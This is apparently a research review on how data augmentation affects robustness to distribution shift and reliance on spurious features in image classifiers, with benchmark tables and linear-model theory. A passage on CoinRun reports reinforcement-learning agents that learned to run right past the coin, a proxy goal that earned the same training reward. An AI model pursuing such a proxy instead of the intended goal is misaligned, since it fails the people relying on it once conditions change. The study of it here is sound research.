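*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) is the main reply to the sceptics. It introduced DeepAugment and ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The original ImageNet instructions asked for photographs only. ImageNet-R is a natural shift because people made the renditions for their own purposes and no program altered the images.

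| Training | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Ten times more labelled images | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Random noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| Stylised images | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

The combination reduced the error on renditions by 10.7 points while the error on ordinary photographs hardly changed, so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain. Taori and colleagues confirm this with their own measure, effective robustness, which is 11.2 points for the combination on ImageNet-R. The augmentations also helped on 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken.

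On other natural shifts, the same methods did little. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from photographs of shopfronts in North America, then tested them on shopfronts in France. The error was 56.7% with standard training, 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment. On a clothing dataset that varied viewpoint, size, zoom and occlusion, performance under new conditions rose by about as much as would be expected from performance under familiar ones.

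These mixed results fit Mintun and colleagues' explanation for the disagreement, which is that the benefits of augmentation may carry over to natural images only when they resemble the generated ones. Stylised training images look somewhat like paintings, and overlaid copies look like blur, but none of the methods generates French architecture. The explanation is hard to test on ImageNet-R because nobody in these experiments has measured how closely images made by AugMix or DeepAugment resemble embroideries or toys.

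*An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found a similar split in data from real applications. On Camelyon17, random augmentation raised accuracy at the new hospital from 70.8% to 82.0%, although results varied by about seven points between runs. On iWildCam, macro F1 at new cameras rose only from 32.0 to 32.2. On a satellite image task, accuracy in the worst region stayed at 34.8%. The random operations include colour changes, which are relevant to differences in staining between hospitals, but no simple operation can replace the vegetation behind an animal or the layout of a city.

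Even a simulation of a particular condition may miss the features that affect a model's performance. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared the models' scores on simulated corruptions with their scores on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night. The correlation was 0.759 when they averaged over all 15 simulated corruptions. It was 0.867 between simulated and real snow, but only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between simulated brightness changes and real night scenes. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. The study used simulated corruptions for testing rather than training, but it suggests that developers cannot tell from an augmentation's name or appearance whether it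 covers a real condition.

### When wide coverage is enough

Widening the training distribution may be all a developer needs from augmentation, if the wider distribution covers all the conditions in which the model will be used and the model performs well within it. This might be possible in a factory with fixed cameras and controlled lighting.

Two findings from Mintun and colleagues make broad coverage more practical than it sounds. Training images that resemble a corruption help a network handle it even when they are a small fraction of the training set. Adding many dissimilar augmentations lowers accuracy only slightly, as long as one that resembles the corruption is present. The network that learned eight kinds of image at once also shows that one model can handle several severe distortions.

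It is hard to know whether the coverage is complete. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the number of possible distortions is unlimited, so nobody can train on them all. Their example is a self-driving car that encounters a shower of confetti for the first time. An average score can also hide such failures. If a model is right on 70% of images inside its coverage and 14% of those outside, and one image in 20 falls outside, its average accuracy is still 67.2%.

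### Retests on newer benchmarks and pretrained models

Siedel and colleagues tested newer augmentation methods on the standard and the dissimilar corruptions. The table gives their results on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. TrivialAugment applies one random operation to each image, and the generated images come from a diffusion model.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on standard corruptions | Accuracy on dissimilar corruptions |
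|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.0% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| AugMix | 62.4% | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| TrivialAugment | 68.0% | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| Generated images | 73.4% | 33.4% | 39.9% |
| Generated images, stylisation and TrivialAugment | 73.1% | 49.3% | 44.7% |

AugMix raised accuracy by about 11 points on the standard corruptions and 3 on the dissimilar ones. The full combination raised it by about 25 points on the standard corruptions and 14 on the dissimilar ones. The generated images alone added about 9 points on both, perhaps because they made the classifier more accurate in general instead of preparing it for particular distortions. Accuracy on clean images rose by 11 points, so the gain on corrupted images may not reflect any effective robustness.

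The pattern also held for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, pretrained on ImageNet. There the full combination gained 7.4 points on the standard corruptions and 3.4 on the dissimilar ones, with almost no change on clean images. Pretraining reduced the benefit of augmentation but did not increase the share of it that carried over to dissimilar corruptions.

Models pretrained on web images create a further problem, because nobody may know which conditions their training data included. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images, and easily found examples similar to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure during pretraining. The researchers created six stranger distortions, such as replacing small tiles of an image with other pictures and cutting the image into bent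 vertical lines. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, these were further from LAION's images than ImageNet-C was (about 70 compared with 40).

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on the new distortions. Scores varied much more than on ImageNet-C, and the average was lower. The lower average is weak evidence that exposure during training explains the ImageNet-C scores, because the researchers deliberately made the hardest levels so difficult that people or a standard model could only guess. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, which counts against a strict version of the sceptical view, since the distortions were designed to be absent from the training data. But the models differed in size, design and training data, so their success cannot be credited to augmentation.

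Two other papers from 2025 report broader benefits. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, models pretrained on ImageNet and trained with augmentation beat some much larger models when the data had no spurious correlation, but models trained from scratch did not show this advantage. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, every augmentation that sometimes produced images close to the originals beat ERM in overall robustness across corruptions, style changes and deliberately misleading alterations. One stylisation method that produced no images close to the originals gave no gain. This result agrees with Mummadi and colleagues' suggestion that augmented images should stay close to natural ones, and is hard to explain if a model improves only on the alterations it has seen.

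### An experiment that could decide the question

The studies above leave two explanations for the success of broad augmentation. Variety may teach a network something general, or a longer list of alterations may simply be more likely to include one that resembles the test. To separate them, researchers would need to increase variety without bringing the training images any closer to the test images. They could do this as follows:

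1. Set aside whole families of variation, both synthetic and natural, before choosing any augmentations. Train from scratch on a dataset whose contents are known, so that pretraining cannot have included the test conditions.
2. Train networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more kinds of augmentation, keeping the number of images and the length of training the same.
3. Measure the distance from each test condition to the nearest augmentation, and keep only the conditions for which this distance stays about the same as the list grows.
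4. Compare effective robustness on those conditions, using several independent training runs for each list.

If augmentation only widens the training distribution, effective robustness on these conditions should stay near zero however many augmentations are added. A rise with the number of augmentations would mean that the networks had learned something from variety that similarity cannot explain. The answer would depend on a good measure of distance, and the current one fails for brightness, so researchers should repeat the analysis with features from several networks. They would also need separate sets of alterations for tuning and for the final test, as Mintun and colleagues recommend, because repeated tuning on the same held-out corruptions would gradually make them part of the training process.

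## Does the trained model stop relying on the spurious feature?

A model can do better in new environments and still rely on the background. It may also have learned to recognise the animal, or the test may contain few images with misleading backgrounds. Determining whether the model still relies on the background requires more specific evidence than an average score.

### What counts as evidence

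Researchers can measure accuracy on test data that reverse the usual link between the spurious feature and the label, as Coloured MNIST does with colour. Accuracy far below chance, like ERM's on that dataset, shows that the model follows the spurious feature. A model that gets most of the reversed images right may still use colour but give it less weight than shape.

A stricter test also removes every training example that breaks the link between the spurious feature and the label. Waterbirds normally includes 240 such photographs, and a method can score well by giving them extra weight. Without them, nothing in the training photographs shows that the background is irrelevant, so a good score must come from the augmentation or from the network's earlier training on other images.

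Researchers can also train a small classifier to predict the background from a network's internal features. If it succeeds, the features contain information about the background, but the final layer may not use it. A network can also have good features for recognising birds and still base its predictions on the water. Roder and Schweighofer tested deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network with ERM and then retrains only its last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.7%, compared with 74.9% for ERM alone.

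Whether the model stops relying on the spurious feature depends on how it was trained. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) retrained the last layer of two networks on images with randomised spurious features. One had been pretrained on ImageNet, and its worst-group accuracy on bird photographs reached 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. The other had been trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs and reached only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% from retraining the whole network. It had never learned to represent the animals well, so its features gave a new last layer little useful information.

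### Swapping the background of every image

Roder and Schweighofer designed Automated Background Swapping, or AutoBackSwap, to work even when no training image breaks the link. It has three steps:

1. **Detect the foreground.** A small network divides each image into a 16 by 16 grid and predicts which squares contain the object. For Waterbirds it learned this from 287 images, which one person labelled in just over four hours.
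2. **Fill in the background.** The program cuts out the object, and a second network paints over the hole.
3. **Recombine at random.** During training, the program picks an object, resizes, rotates and shifts it, and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background.

The detector uses a strict threshold to cut out the bird, so that little background comes with it, and a looser one to clear the background, so that no part of the bird remains.

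The program picks waterbird or landbird at random and takes the background from a photograph of that class. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so the result is nearly the same as choosing land or water with equal probability, which would be ideal but requires a label for every background. The classifier trains only on recombined images, so its training data excludes the unaltered originals, which would preserve part of the correlation.

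The researchers trained classifiers on Waterbirds with and without the minority groups. Group DRO, listed in the table below, minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Chang and colleagues' 2021 method uses exact outlines of every bird to add images with the background replaced and images with the bird removed.

| Method | Worst group, with minority groups | Worst group, without them | Average accuracy, without them |
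|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| ERM with heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% | 61.5% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 22.0% | 65.0% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| AutoBackSwap | about 93% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

A classifier that used only the background would score zero on the worst group and 50% on average, so ERM trained without minority groups still used the bird to some extent. DFR, group DRO and CORAL all did worse than ERM in this setting, because they need examples that break the link between bird and background. AutoBackSwap lost almost no accuracy when the minority groups were removed.

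Waterbirds suits this method unusually well because its test images are also birds pasted onto backgrounds. Spawrious lacks this advantage because a text-to-image model generated each of its pictures whole. The pictures show four dog breeds in six settings, such as snow and jungle. In the one-to-one tasks, 90% of each breed's training images show one setting and 10% show a setting that all breeds share. In the many-to-many tasks, two breeds share one pair of settings in training, the other two share another pair, and the test swaps the pairs.

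Roder and Schweighofer also built Spurious Vehicles, a synthetic dataset of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings, with the same many-to-many design. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Task | ERM | Heavy augmentation | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 31.6% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 11.3% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
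| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 25.9% | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 50.9% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 28.5% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 19.6% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Spurious Vehicles | 9.5% | 2.1% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

Swapping helped on every task except the easiest, where ERM already did well. The classifier may have reached only 64.3% on the hardest many-to-many task because it still used the background, or because some breeds are hard to see in some settings. AutoBackSwap reached 90.1% on Spurious Vehicles when it used exact outlines instead of the detector's rough ones, so imperfect cutting explains part of the remaining error there.

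Large pretrained models did not consistently solve the problem. CLIP, which matches images to captions, beat every trained method on three of the six Spawrious tasks without training on them, but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 31.5%.

### How good the masks and backgrounds must be

Roder and Schweighofer varied each step on Waterbirds without minority groups. Coarser grids of 8 by 8 or 4 by 4 squares substantially lowered worst-group accuracy. Finer grids helped a little, but only with enough labelled images.

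Accuracy fell slightly when the labels marked too much as foreground, by including any square with even one pixel of bird, but sharply when they marked too little, by including only squares entirely inside the bird. A likely reason for the sharp fall is that parts of the original bird remained in the background, so a pasted landbird could end up beside the edge of a duck.

The quality of the painted background mattered much less. Scrambling the pixels or filling the hole with the image's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. The rule for choosing backgrounds also made little difference. Drawing from all backgrounds regardless of class still gave 91.7%.

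### Why heavy augmentation may have hurt

The heavy augmentation combined three common techniques. Mixup averages two images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. Colour jitter changes colours at random. Worst-group accuracy fell in every task, although Roder and Schweighofer had expected these techniques to help. On Waterbirds, accuracy on validation images was about the same with and without them, so a general failure to learn does not explain the drop there. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that the techniques strengthened the classifier's bias towards the background, but they did not test this.

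An experiment in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) also supports the suggestion for CutMix. When cars appeared on an unusual background, classifiers lost 15.3 points of accuracy with ERM, 12.6 with mixup and 45.0 with CutMix. A plausible explanation is that a CutMix rectangle may contain only grass, yet the label still shifts towards the class of the image the rectangle came from. Training then rewards the model for predicting that class from grass alone.

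### How augmentation changes the order of learning

Augmentation can also reduce reliance on a spurious feature that remains correlated with the label. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, argue that augmentation changes which features a network learns first. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, the loss does little to drive further learning, so the network may never learn a useful feature that is slow to learn.

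They analyse a two-layer network in which each input contains one useful feature and strong random noise unique to that input. Let g be the strength of the network's response to a useful feature, and ρ the share of training examples that contain it. Early in training, ignoring constants, g grows as

dg/dt = ρ · g^(q−1)

where q is at least 3 and depends on the network's activation function. The time needed to learn the feature is proportional to 1/ρ. Meanwhile, the network can memorise an example by its noise, in a time proportional to n/σ^q, where n is the number of examples and σ is the strength of the noise. The feature wins the race only if ρ is well above σ^q/n.

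Suppose n is 1,000 and σ^q is 50, so the threshold is 0.05. If most cows face right and only 1% of the images show a cow facing left, the network will learn what right-facing cows look like and memorise the left-facing images. Flipping images at random doubles the number of distinct images, which lowers the threshold to 0.025. It also gives each direction a share of 0.5, so the network can learn both.

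Shen and colleagues prove that, in their model, a network trained without augmentation reaches perfect training accuracy but does little better than guessing on new examples that contain the rare features. If augmentation makes all the features equally common, the network's error on new examples is close to zero. The theorems describe the network when it first fits all its training data, so they do not rule out a different result after longer training.

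They sketch how the argument extends to spurious features but don't prove it formally. A spurious feature gains strength in proportion to the difference between its frequencies in the two classes. Altering the data so that the feature takes several forms makes each form rarer, so the model learns each one more slowly.

To test this, they added a horizontal line of random pixels to some small photographs of cats and dogs. In one version, the line was in row 9 of 32 for cats and row 22 for dogs, counting from the top. One augmentation moved only the line, by up to two rows. The line stayed in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs, so its position still identified the class perfectly whenever it appeared.

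Even so, moving the line improved accuracy on test images that had no line. Random cropping, which moves the whole picture, sometimes helped more. When the original lines were in adjacent rows (15 and 16), the moved lines from different classes overlapped, and accuracy barely depended on how many training images had a line.

These results show that the networks learned more about cats and dogs, but not that they ignored the line. Testing them on cats with a line in the lower half would have shown how much they still relied on it. Under this account, augmentation could also do harm. If an alteration makes a bird's shape harder to learn but leaves the colour of the water easy to learn, the network may learn the colour first.

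### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Experiments with the video game CoinRun give some idea of how many training examples must break the link between a spurious feature and the reward. The agent, a network, controls a character that starts at the left of each level and must reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level, because they had learned to go right, which earned the same reward in training as going to the coin.

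Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and changing more levels reduced it further. On Waterbirds, the background doesn't match the bird in about 5% of the training photographs, yet ERM still does badly on the worst group. This may be because a classifier can memorise those 240 photographs, whereas CoinRun generates its levels by program and offers far more variety.

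An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often this happens when the coin is invisible. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the right still collected it in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed randomly. This was only 3.63% above the invisible-coin baseline, and the difference might simply reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

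A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that the original agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. An agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. It generalised well beyond the positions seen in training, which is evidence against the strictest form of the view that augmentation only widens the training distribution.

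The result did not hold in a maze task. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then enlarged the region in which it could appear during training. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variation needed therefore depends on the task, and 2% will not always be enough.

The CoinRun agent also shows why evidence from inside a model can mislead. One part of the agent chose moves and another estimated future reward, and the two had learned different spurious features. The estimate was highest next to the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

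### Suppressing one spurious feature and strengthening another

Most of these experiments involve one spurious feature, while real photographs contain many. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two at once. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars appear on a matching background, such as an alley for an urban car or a forest road for a country car, and 95% appear beside a matching object, such as a stop sign or a cow. Both match in 90.25% of the images, and neither does in 0.25%.

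The table shows how many points of accuracy each method lost compared with its average on the usual mixture. In two rows, group DRO had labels for only one of the spurious features. The researchers devised the last-layer ensemble as a remedy.

| Training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| AugMix | 10.3 | 12.1 | 70.2 |
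| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When group DRO had labels for the background only, the accuracy lost to unusual backgrounds fell, but the accuracy lost to unusual objects more than doubled. Labels for the object only had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, because reducing the model's reliance on one spurious feature increased its reliance on the other.

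A similar pattern appeared on ImageNet. Many training photographs in the "carton" class carry a Chinese watermark, and adding one to test images lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining a network's last layer on stylised images reduced its reliance on texture but increased its reliance on the watermark. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points before this retraining and by 36 points after it. But ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class, so the difference is three images, and the UrbanCars evidence is much stronger.

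Their remedy is to train a separate last layer for each augmentation on top of shared features. A small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a test image most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. No single layer then has to handle augmentations that work against each other, but the developer still has to know every spurious feature in advance.

Some spurious features also have more influence than others. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers trained with informative backgrounds generalised worse than those trained with informative watermarks, and that those trained with both fell in between. The paper suggests that removing a weak spurious feature could make a model more dependent on a strong one, but does not test this directly.

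### When edits cover only some features

Alavi explains the Whac-A-Mole effect with a simple model. An input has one useful feature, called the core, and several spurious ones. Each agrees with the label a certain share u of the time, independently of the others. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives each feature a vote of strength

s = ln(u / (1 − u))

for the class it points to. The prediction is correct if the votes for the right class outweigh the votes against it. Randomising a feature in every training image reduces its vote to zero and leaves the other votes unchanged.

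Suppose the car's shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, the background 95% and the object 85%. Their votes are then 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. The table gives the total vote for the right class when the shape points to the right answer but other features do not. A negative total means the model is wrong.

| Randomised in training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
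| Neither | 0.99 | 3.41 | −2.48 |
| Object | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 |
| Background | 3.93 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Both | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Randomising the object makes the model fail on cars with a misleading background, which it previously got right. The model gives the background no more weight than before, but the object no longer helps the shape outweigh it. The worst total still rises, from −2.48 to −0.75. Alavi proves that covering more spurious features never lowers worst-group accuracy in the model, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups. The group DRO results on UrbanCars fit this, because the loss with both features unusual shrank even when one of the other losses grew.

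Complete coverage is not always necessary. In the example, randomising only the background makes every total positive, because the shape outweighs the object.

Alavi tested the theory on pictures of cats and dogs with four added features: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern. Each feature matched the label 95% of the time. Standard training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) scored 99.2% on the usual mixture and 0% on the worst group. Augmentation covering all four features raised the worst-group score to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Across 512 combinations of covered features and test groups, 72.5% showed a significant change, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction.

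The theory wrongly predicted that accuracy would not change in groups where only covered features were misleading. It fell by 8.5 points on average, mostly because of images in which the animal was hard to recognise and the spurious features had indicated the right answer.

In a further test of whether wide variation teaches general robustness, Alavi added four more spurious features and randomised only the original four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images in which only the new features were misleading, so randomising the original features gave no protection against the new ones.

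The effect also appeared in photographs. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with a watermark that agreed with the label 90% of the time. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

### Checkers that accept bad edits

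Developers who generate edits automatically often use another model to check them. The checker may accept an edit that changed the object itself, such as one that turned a landbird into a waterbird but kept the label "landbird". Training on such an edit teaches the model to rely less on the core feature, in this case the bird.

Let p be the share of examples in which the core agrees with the label, and δ the share of accepted edits that damage it. In Alavi's logistic model, every group stays correct as long as δ is below

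δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

where R is the sum of the uncovered features' votes and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)). In the car example, a developer who randomises only the background can tolerate 6.25% bad edits. Randomising the object too raises the limit to 50%.

Training is far more fragile when the data contain no noise. If a spurious feature that the augmentation doesn't cover always agrees with the label, one bad edit can make that feature the only one that fits every training example. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, a single bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance to bad edits.

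Deep networks were also sensitive to bad edits. When only the backgrounds of the bird photographs were randomised, a bad-edit rate of 5% lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi's initial tolerance of 10% for this case was too high. A revised formula that accounts for the smaller number of waterbirds gives 3%, but Alavi derived it after seeing the failure. On the cat and dog pictures, accuracy fell gradually, without the sharp threshold that the linear theory predicts.

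Alavi's remedy, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), works in rounds:

1. Propose possible edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark, and discard results that the checker rejects.
2. Measure how much each kind of edit changes the model's output, and compare this with edits known to be irrelevant.
3. Inspect a random sample of the accepted edits, and drop any kind that damages the object too often.
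4. Retrain on the remaining edits with a consistency penalty, then repeat until no edit changes the output more than the irrelevant ones do.

On the birds with watermarks, PEEL reached 98.2%, the same as when Alavi specified both features in advance. Without the inspection it reached 85.6%, because edits that replaced the bird entered the training set. On UrbanCars, PEEL reached 94.1%, compared with 20.0% for ERM and 86.9% for DFR, which uses group labels. These results depend on exact edits, and the UrbanCars score fell to 72.0% when a generative model made them.

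PEEL also gives an upper bound on error for edited data. Apart from allowances for limited samples, it is:

error on ordinary data + (share of accepted edits that change the prediction) / (1 − bad-edit rate)

The calculation uses the kind of edit that gives the largest second term, and a cautious estimate of the bad-edit rate. In the bird experiments, the bound held in all 20 cases but was loose, at about 8% when the measured value was below 2%. The bound does not cover spurious features that no edit changes, or several edits applied together.

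### Telling removal from weakening

A model can have high worst-group accuracy and still rely on a spurious feature. In the car example, a model trained with only the background randomised classifies every group correctly when the shape is informative. But the object still adds its full 1.73 to the model's score, so it may determine the prediction when the car is half hidden.

A direct test changes only the spurious feature. For example, researchers could place the same bird on land and on water and compare the model's scores for "waterbird". If the model has stopped using the background, the score should change no more than when they replace one forest with another. In Alavi's experiment with four added features, the measured influence averaged 0.10 for features the augmentation covered and 5.27 for those it didn't. The model had nearly stopped relying on the covered features, at least in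 the versions that appeared in training.

Comparing scores is more sensitive than counting changed answers. When the cat and dog pictures had eight spurious features, changing any one rarely altered the answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no spurious features in three of five runs, while a test based on scores found all eight. Researchers should also change several features at once, and try kinds of background absent from both the original photographs and the augmentation.

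If the background no longer affects the model's output but a small classifier can still read it from the internal features, later fine-tuning on biased data could restore the reliance by changing only the last layer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says it remains unclear how to mitigate shortcuts effectively when a model is pretrained and then fine-tuned.

The same survey notes that tests for known shortcuts do not show whether a model uses meaningful features instead. Roder and Schweighofer also warn that their method does not address spurious features in the foreground. For example, a classifier could ignore every background and still recognise waterbirds by a watermark printed over them.

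## Which features of an environment should be randomised?

Swapping backgrounds at random can remove useful information along with the misleading kind. A blurred grey shape may well be an elephant in a dry Kenyan savanna but is almost certainly something else in a Guatemalan forest. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that developers should randomise only the parts of an environment that do not help prediction in other environments.

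### Four kinds of feature

They sort the features of an input by whether each one varies between environments and whether it helps to predict the label across all environments, including new ones. The examples come from iWildCam, a dataset of camera-trap photographs.

| Kind of feature | Varies between environments | Helps prediction in new environments | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | No | Yes | The animal's shape |
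| Noise | No | No | The direction the animal faces |
| Useful environment feature | Yes | Yes | Savanna or forest |
| Spurious environment feature | Yes | No | The position of two trees |

The position of two trees in an image is unrelated to species across all possible cameras. It can still predict species in the training data, because each camera has one view and only certain animals pass that camera.

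Augmentations differ in which of these features they replace with random values:

- Generic augmentation changes only noise. Flipping a photograph, for example, changes the direction the animal faces but leaves the habitat and the trees recognisable.
- Environment-invariant augmentation changes both kinds of environment feature. Pasting the animal onto a background from any camera does this.
- Targeted augmentation changes only the spurious environment features. Pasting the animal onto a background from a similar habitat moves the trees but keeps the savanna.

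Ilse et al.'s algorithm selects the augmentations that hide the environment most completely. The goal is environment-invariant augmentation, which is appropriate only if the environment contains no useful information.

### A linear model of new environments

Gao and colleagues compare the three types of augmentation in a linear regression problem. Each environment has a list of attributes μ, some useful and some spurious, which nature draws independently from a normal distribution with variance τ². The label depends on the object and on the useful attributes:

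y = a · object + β · μ_useful + noise

The model's input features equal the attributes plus random noise of variance σ², much as a photograph gives an imperfect view of the habitat. The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² measures variation between environments relative to variation within each one.

A small example shows how a spurious feature gains weight. Suppose there is one useful attribute with β = 1, one spurious attribute, and σ² = 0.1. Both attributes equal 1 in the only training environment. A regression without a constant term cannot separate their effects, so it gives each a weight of 0.48. In a new environment where the useful attribute is 1 and the spurious one is −1, the two contributions cancel and the model predicts 0 on average, although the average label is 1. More examples from the original environment would not change the weights, but adding a second training environment with attributes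 1 and −1 would change them to 0.91 and 0. Targeted augmentation produces those same weights from the first environment alone.

The theorems extend this to many features. They assume unlimited examples from each of D training environments and are stated in terms of excess risk, which is the average squared error in new environments minus that of the best possible linear model. There are p environment features, of which p_u are useful.

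Without augmentation, and with fewer environments than environment features, the expected excess risk is at least

τ²‖β‖² · γ²/(1 + γ²) · (1 − D/p)

The reason is that the attributes of D environments span at most D of the p possible directions, and the training data contain no information about how the label changes along the others. On average, a fraction 1 − D/p of the squared length of β lies in those other directions.

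Targeted augmentation makes the spurious features useless in training, so the regression gives them a weight of zero. It then has to learn only p_u weights. The expected excess risk is at most

τ²‖β‖² · γ²/(1 + γ²) · [1/D + 2(p_u + 2) ln(4Dp_u) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)]

Here r is any number between 0 and 1 for which D exceeds 2(p_u + 2) ln(4Dp_u)/(1 − r)². This bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/D.

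Environment-invariant augmentation also removes the useful environment features. The model gives every environment feature a weight of zero, and its excess risk is exactly τ²‖β‖² · γ²/(1 + γ²). This risk does not depend on the number of environments, so collecting more of them does not reduce it.

### The result with 200 environments

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues set γ² to 10 and used 5 useful and 500 spurious dimensions. With 200 training environments and r = 0.2, the formulas give the following values, in units of τ²‖β‖²:

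| Augmentation | Calculation | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10/11 × (1 − 200/505) | At least 0.55 |
| Targeted | 10/11 × (1/200 + 14 ln 4000 / (200 × 3²)) | At most 0.06 |
| Environment-invariant | 10/11 | 0.91 |

Without augmentation, a developer would need at least 470 environments to match the excess risk that targeted augmentation guarantees with 200.

Generic augmentation has the same lower bound as no augmentation. With unlimited examples from each environment, the regression already gives the noise features the right weight, so randomising them does not improve the model. Generic augmentation also leaves the useful and spurious attributes unchanged in each training environment, so the model still cannot separate them.

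In simulations, generic augmentation made no difference with 100,000 examples in total, but with 5,000 it reduced the error in new environments. A model with few examples can memorise each one by its noise, and randomising the noise prevents that. With 5,000 examples, environment-invariant augmentation also did better than both ordinary training and generic augmentation when there were few environments, but fell behind as the number of environments grew. Targeted augmentation gave slightly higher error in the training environments when there were few of them, because memorising the spurious features lowers the error there.

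The model covers only one source of spurious correlation. In it, a spurious feature harms performance by substituting for a useful environment feature, and if β is zero, every excess risk in the table is zero. In Waterbirds, the background misleads classifiers even though it adds no information about the label when the bird is clearly visible. Gao and colleagues measure average performance over new environments of the same general kind, whereas Arjovsky and his co-authors want a model that performs well however the spurious correlation changes. A classifier that uses habitat will do worse on an elephant in a European zoo. Gao and colleagues accept this for camera traps, which photograph wild animals where they live.

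### Camera traps, microscope slides and bird calls

They then designed a targeted augmentation for each of three real datasets.

The augmentation for iWildCam cut the animal out of a photograph and pasted it onto an empty photograph, one with no animal in it, from a camera that had recorded the same species in training. Existing detection software supplied the animals' outlines. The dataset has 243 training cameras, and 48,021 of its 129,809 training images are empty.

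For Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from five hospitals, the augmentation varied the strength of the stain. In the training hospitals, a simple threshold on colour can partly separate tumour from normal tissue, but this link is spurious. Cell shape also varies between hospitals, because their patients were at different stages of cancer, which affects how the tissue looks. Most patients at two of the training hospitals had earlier-stage cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had later-stage cancer. An augmentation that hid every difference between hospitals would therefore also hide evidence of cancer.

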